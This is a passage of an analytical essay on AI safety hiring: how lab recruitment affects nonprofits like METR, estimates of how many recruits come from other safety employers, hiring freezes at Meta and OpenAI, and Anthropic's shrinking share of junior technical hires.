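This evidence suggests that skill is the main limit on METR's research hiring, and that location and METR's own restraint shrink the pool further. METR could test this by publishing how many applicants pass its work tests, how many receive offers and why people decline. Pay in shares would be the problem if most people with offers chose a lab instead, while a very low pass rate would point to skill, or possibly to the tests themselves.

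### Too few applicants, or too few that employers accept?

Other employers report a surplus of applicants. In a recent set of 25 interviews, 18 experienced professionals described trying to move into AI safety, and seven leaders and recruiters in the field described hiring. The professionals had worked for an average of 15 years, in areas including technology, law, government, health care and operations. Hiring managers said they received hundreds of applications for a single post, and one organization received 670 for a special projects job.

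Employers cannot look closely at that many applicants. Reading 670 applications takes 56 hours at five minutes each, and less than six hours at 30 seconds each, the shortest time anyone mentioned. Applicants' use of AI makes the sorting harder. Recruiters described CVs that matched the advert too exactly to be genuine, and candidates who could not discuss the experience they had listed.

One hiring manager routinely found at least 20 applicants per round who seemed qualified to go straight to the next stage. Yet posts stayed empty for months, and several of the professionals thought employers would rather leave a post empty than risk a bad hire. One of these professionals went through eight stages over eight months, including eight hours of tests, for a job managing a small team.

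The interviews suggest two reasons why a suitable person might not be hired. Employers often looked for signs of familiarity with the AI safety community, such as its vocabulary, events and training programmes, which someone with 20 years in another profession is unlikely to have. Three organizations also said they found outside credentials hard to judge. Their caution has some basis. One employer found that people with impressive CVs in operations did surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone with a less obvious background did very well. Since the CVs were a poor guide in both directions, this supports testing more people from outside.

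Most of the professionals came to the interviewers after reading an earlier article on the same problem, so people with frustrating experiences were probably more likely to volunteer. The sample also mixes those who had found a safety job with those still looking. Much of the evidence concerns operations, management and policy, so it has little bearing on METR's search for researchers. A lab may struggle to find another interpretability researcher even if a lawyer can't get a job in AI safety.

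The field seems to have enough applicants for operations and general management jobs but too little ability, or willingness, to choose among them. It also seems to have too few senior researchers. An employer outside the labs that loses an operations manager to a lab could probably replace her with a newcomer if it accepted candidates from other professions, but it may find no candidates to replace a research lead.

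### What s and r might be

Nobody has measured either number. The best evidence on s is Barnes's list of 30 people at Anthropic who, she says, had earlier spent years on technical safety elsewhere. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* puts Anthropic's safety staff at 40 researchers. If that is right and includes all 30, 75% of the staff came from other safety employers. If Anthropic has 200 safety researchers, the fewest that "hundreds" could mean, the share is 15%, or 30% counting the similar number of people Barnes was less sure about. With a larger staff the share would be lower, unless many of the people she did not name had also worked in safety before.

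Those percentages describe people who joined over several years. The share among this year's recruits is probably lower, at least if safety is defined broadly, because Anthropic has grown too fast to keep finding experienced people at the old rate and now hires specialists in subjects such as explosives and fraud. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also had most of the losses on Barnes's list, and they can afford replacements more easily than nonprofits and universities.

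Estimates of how many METR staff came from within the field depend heavily on who counts as already being in it. Barnes first said that only two or three of them had held full-time technical safety jobs before METR. A critic recognized about half the staff from the AI safety community and named 14, including Barnes. She replied that many of those had been students, grantmakers or part-time contributors, but agreed that about five staff met her definition, including one the critic had missed. If METR had 30 staff then, s was about 17% by her definition and close to 50% by the critic's.

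The evidence on r is weaker. METR and AISI both grew while the labs were hiring heavily, so both at least replaced anyone they lost. But they had new money and recruited partly from other safety employers, so their growth does not show how often newcomers fill vacancies created by lab hiring. The long delays in the interviews suggest that r is low in the first few months after a departure and rises later. It is presumably higher for junior and operations posts than for research leads.

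The next table applies the highest and lowest main estimates of s to a lab that hires 40 people. The values of r are only illustrative.

| Share from other safety employers (s) | Share replaced by newcomers (r) | Field gains | Other employers end up short by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 80% | 39 | 1 |
| 15% | 20% | 35 | 5 |
| 75% | 80% | 34 | 6 |
| 75% | 20% | 16 | 24 |

If s is as low as 15%, r hardly matters and lab hiring mostly enlarges the field. If s is 75%, the effect on the field's size depends almost entirely on whether other employers can find newcomers. The first case is more plausible for a lab's misuse analysts and junior staff, and the second for its senior alignment researchers. One average for a whole lab would hide this difference, so it would be better to estimate s and r separately for each kind of job.

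A lab that reported where its new safety staff came from would reveal s. The large funders could estimate r by asking each organization they support to list everyone who left for a lab during the year, and to record a year later whether someone had filled the post, how long it took, and what that person did before. If the replacement came from another safety employer, the funder would need to ask that employer the same questions. With 20 or 30 such departures a year, one analyst could trace every chain of replacements by hand.

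## Hiring freezes, slowdowns and the shift to senior staff

When a lab stops hiring, nonprofits and government institutes lose fewer people to it, but people trying to enter the field have fewer openings to apply for. Some labs have announced company-wide freezes or slowdowns since 2023. There seems to be no public report of a lab freezing hiring for its safety team specifically, though outsiders could easily miss such a freeze.

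### Freezes and slowdowns at the labs

Meta stopped hiring for its AI division in August 2025, after recruiting more than 50 AI experts over several months, according to Verdict's *Meta suspends AI hiring amid structural reorganisation* (2025). After The Wall Street Journal first reported the freeze, a Meta spokesperson confirmed it and called it "basic organizational planning", according to People Matters. Meta did not disclose how long the freeze would last.

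The freeze also barred staff from moving between teams in the division, and outside hires, presumably including safety researchers, needed approval from Alexandr Wang, the chief AI officer, according to Quartz's *Meta said to be pausing its very expensive AI hiring spree*. The ban on transfers made this freeze unusually strict because it also stopped teams from growing by reassignment, which is how Anthropic's security teams grew in 2026.

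In January 2026, Sam Altman told a livestreamed town hall that OpenAI planned to "dramatically slow down how quickly we grow" because AI let it do much more with fewer people (Gairola (2026), *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Plans To 'Dramatically Slow Down' Hiring*). He added that this was not a freeze, according to dev.ua's *Sam Altman said OpenAI plans to "dramatically slow" its hiring pace*.

Money may have been another reason. Tangermann writes in *Sam Altman Says OpenAI Is Slashing Its Hiring Pace* that OpenAI badly needed revenue and that Altman had sent staff a "code red" memo the month before, telling them to focus on improving ChatGPT. The reason matters to job-seekers because a slowdown caused by a shortage of money can end with the next round of investment, while one caused by better AI will probably continue as the AI improves.

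There is little sign of the slowdown afterwards. OpenAI had roughly 700 open roles in early March, and later that month news outlets reported that it planned to nearly double its workforce during the year. Some safety hiring also continued, since OpenAI announced its new head of preparedness eight days after Altman spoke. But it had advertised that post before the slowdown, and one senior appointment is weak evidence about junior applicants' prospects.

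Anthropic also slowed its hiring in 2024, when Dario Amodei wanted to maintain its hiring standards. For Google DeepMind, the evidence is only a comparison with its rivals. According to a summary of Rob Wiblin's interview with Rohin Shah, who leads the company's AGI safety and alignment team, it was recruiting fewer people than Anthropic or OpenAI at the time, though it still had vacancies. That could mean a slowdown, or just that the other two were growing unusually fast.

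### How a safety team can shrink unnoticed

A lab can freeze hiring without announcing it. Suppose six people leave a 40-person safety team each year and its manager is not allowed to replace them. After two years the team has 28 people, but no one has been laid off, the team has the same name and leader, and the lab has announced nothing for journalists to report. By contrast, when OpenAI disbanded its seven-person Mission Alignment team, it made the news, even though all seven moved to other jobs at the company.

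Job adverts may not reveal a hiring freeze. Some employers keep a general advert up all year to collect applications, whether or not they have a post to fill. Others take adverts down because they have enough applicants, which looks like a freeze from outside. A freeze on safety hiring is even harder to detect when safety staff work inside product or training teams, because a manager can replace a departing safety researcher with an engineer who does other work.

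The best outside evidence of a hiring freeze would probably come from people who have just left the lab. They know whether it was looking for a replacement, and many could say so without revealing anything about its research. A former employee's report of several unfilled posts on one team is better evidence than the absence of a job advert.

### Who bears the cost

A hiring freeze first hurts people who are partway through an application. They may have spent weeks on tests and interviews for a post that no longer exists, and turned down other work while they waited. Fellows are also vulnerable because their contracts end on a fixed date. More than 35% of Anthropic's past fellows joined the company full-time. If 50 fellows finished during a freeze, 17 or 18 might miss out on jobs that an earlier cohort would have got, and their weekly pay would stop at the same time.

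Hiring freezes hurt experienced staff less than newcomers because experienced staff already have jobs. When a lab hires a researcher from another employer, that researcher's old job opens up, and filling it can open another, until a newcomer takes the last one. A freeze prevents this chain of vacancies. Newcomers then don't get the jobs that would have brought them into the field, while the researchers who would have moved up miss a promotion or a pay rise.

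A hiring freeze also hurts the lab's senior staff somewhat, since they have to take over or drop the work of colleagues who leave and aren't replaced. But people with several years of safety research experience can usually find another employer. METR, for example, has posts it struggles to fill.

The wider economy shows tentative signs of the same pattern. In a March 2026 working paper described by TechInformed, Anthropic economists Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory found no systematic rise in unemployment in the occupations most exposed to generative AI, but some evidence that employers had slowed their hiring of people aged 22 to 25. Slower hiring doesn't appear in layoff counts because no one is dismissed.

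A lab can pause model training without freezing hiring. At the end of November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. A delay like this could even increase demand for safety staff, because there is more safety work to do before training starts. A lab could also train a new model at full speed while its safety team hires nobody.

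### What the labs advertise

A lab can hire heavily without opening many research roles. Jean-Stanislas Denain and Campbell Hutcheson examined the open roles at OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind in early March 2026 for Epoch AI's *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (2026). They found that sales and related work had become the largest category at both OpenAI and Anthropic.

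| Share of open roles | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Sales and related work, a year earlier | 17% | 18% |
| Sales and related work, March 2026 | 31% | 28% |
| Part of this that helps customers adopt AI, March 2026 | 11% | 17% |
| Research, March 2026 | 12% | 7% |

The figure of 700 open roles at OpenAI comes from the same article, which lists 21 chip development jobs as 3% of the total. If 7% were in research, the company had about 50 research roles open.

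As with safety headcount, the number of research openings can grow while their share of all openings shrinks. If a lab goes from 40 research openings out of 200 to 50 out of 700, a researcher has ten more jobs to apply for. Denain and Hutcheson give no earlier figure for research, so their article doesn't show whether its share of openings at the two labs rose or fell.

The article is less useful for safety jobs, because it has no safety category and does not explain its method for sorting the adverts. An interpretability researcher probably counted as research, but someone who investigates fraud or writes rules for users could have ended up under engineering, policy or operations. The 50 research roles at OpenAI therefore include an unknown number of safety jobs and leave out others. Denain and Hutcheson also warn that a single advert for a research engineer might lead to one hire, ten or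 none.

### Fewer beginners at Anthropic

Anthropic has published much more detail about whom it hires. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, October 2026) reported that junior people made up a shrinking share of the company's technical staff. The study drew on employment records, logs of AI use, staff surveys, calendars, interviewers' score cards and interviews with 17 employees, according to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the study.

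Between early 2025 and mid-2026, the junior share of technical hires fell from 27% to 9%, and the junior share of all technical staff fell from 21% to 14%. By mid-2026, only 6% of adverts for technical jobs were for juniors. In non-technical departments, the junior share stayed at about a quarter.

In January 2026, managers in the core technical departments began to talk about needing fewer juniors. By April, the engineering and research teams had made junior hiring a lower priority. When the company surveyed its managers that month, roughly one in three of those in machine learning, and one in five of those in software, reported that AI had led them to hire fewer people.

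Anthropic was still growing quickly, however. According to the study, as quoted in Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026), the company had tripled in size in a year and technical hiring was still rising in absolute terms. The technical share of the workforce fell from 61% to 56% only because sales, finance and recruiting grew faster.

If Anthropic had grown from 1,000 to 3,000 employees, these figures imply that its technical staff would have risen from 610 to 1,680, and the number of juniors among them from about 128 to about 235. That is an increase of more than 80% in junior staff, even though their share of technical staff would have fallen by a third. The calculation is rough, and the periods behind the percentages do not match exactly, but the company probably employs more junior technical people than it did in early 2025.

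New hires are a better guide to a beginner's chances. The junior share of hires fell to a third of its earlier level, so Anthropic must have hired fewer junior people unless it tripled its technical hiring.

### Agents and judgment

The study links the change to AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. By August 2026, agents at Anthropic were working six hours for every hour employees worked. In the research organization, the ratio was 19 to 1.

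To calculate these ratios, Wilmers and colleagues added up the running time of agents that employees had started themselves, leaving out any wait of more than 30 minutes. They compared this total with 40 hours a week per employee. If one employee's agent starts five helper agents that each run for an hour, they add five hours to the total. The ratio therefore measures how much people use agents. It does not mean that agents do six times as much useful work as people, or that they replaced six employees for each one who remains.

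Anthropic's managers now put more weight on autonomy and judgment, and less on technical expertise and the ability to carry out a plan. The researchers found this by using software to count the skills interviewers mentioned in score cards for thousands of people hired since 2024. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, gave a similar account in an interview quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic doesn't need junior engineers anymore thanks to AI*, saying that "the returns on intuition are much greater than before". An experienced researcher used to need a large team to run experiments, but can now give much of that work to Claude.

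Senior staff's limited attention may also be part of the explanation. *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that 80% of the elapsed time in employees' sessions with Claude was spent waiting for a person to respond. Junior hires need senior colleagues' attention too, so if that attention limits a team's output, each new junior competes for it with agents that are already waiting.

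The study warrants caution because Anthropic sells the agents whose effects it describes, and it published the results shortly before it sold shares to the public. Outside researchers questioned the company's motives and framing in a Guardian article summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026). Anthropic released only totals and charts, so nobody else can check the calculations.

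The fall in the junior share is probably real, and AI is probably one of the main causes, but the study cannot show how much of the fall is due to AI. The managers' answers point to AI. If Anthropic had become choosier only because it is now famous and gets many more experienced applicants, junior hiring should have fallen in sales and finance too, but it did not.

### Whether safety jobs follow the same pattern

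The published percentages separate only technical from non-technical departments, so they do not show what happened in safety teams. Alignment and interpretability researchers spend much of their time designing and running experiments on models, so their work resembles the rest of Anthropic's research, where agents are used most. A safety team that can give its routine experiments to agents has the same reason as any other team to prefer a senior researcher to a beginner.

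The pattern fits misuse work less well, because labs hire misuse specialists mainly for their subject knowledge, which is closer to the technical expertise that managers now emphasize less. But most of these specialists have years of experience in another profession, so these jobs offer little to recent graduates either.

Anthropic's fellows presumably do not count as hires unless the company later gives them a job. As the fellowship has grown, Anthropic may have shifted some of its entry-level recruiting from junior jobs to four-month trials. If so, beginners can still get in, but more of them risk not getting a job afterward. The company has opened the better-paid Residency for senior people from other fields.

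Outside the labs, a small survey of job adverts also found few openings for beginners. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) covers 69 roles that eight safety organizations had open on June 17, 2026. Only 6% were clearly open to people early in their careers, while 46% had senior titles. Eleven adverts named a minimum number of years' experience, and the median was four.

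Eleven adverts are too few to describe a field, and several may come from one employer that reuses the same template, as the site acknowledges. Three organizations also account for most of the roles in the sample. The site's *Coverage roster* lists 24 at the interpretability company Goodfire, 15 at the Center for AI Safety and 12 at Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, leaving 18 for the other five organizations. METR had only three, though it has used a single advert for all its research applicants. The site names no author and belongs to a GitHub account called bg820, so readers cannot judge the compiler's experience or interests, though they can check the classification because the code is public.

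The rules for sorting the adverts may make the market look more senior than it is. As *Method & limitations* (2026) explains, any title containing "manager", "lead" or "founding" counts as senior, which could include an office manager. A "Research Engineer" role has no level unless the advert asks for a minimum number of years. About 48% of the roles are neither clearly senior nor clearly open to beginners, so the share that a beginner could get is between 6% and roughly 54%.

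A snapshot from one day also cannot show a shift towards senior staff. Entry-level safety jobs were scarce before agents became common. An older 80,000 Hours analysis, *Understanding trends in our AI job postings*, noted the lack of entry-level positions on the organisation's job board. It added that employers often wanted people with many years or decades of experience but might not advertise those posts publicly. At nonprofits, the shortage of people to supervise juniors is enough to explain much of the scarcity of entry-level jobs.

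If lab safety teams do follow the rest of Anthropic's technical staff in hiring fewer juniors, other safety employers would lose more people to them. Suppose a lab fills 100 safety posts, its junior recruits are all new to the field, and half of its experienced recruits come from other safety employers. Suppose also that those employers replace a fifth of the people they lose with newcomers. They would end up about 29 people short if the lab hired 27 juniors, and about 36 short if it hired nine. Beginners would fare worse, because they would lose 18 jobs at the lab and gain at most about two elsewhere.
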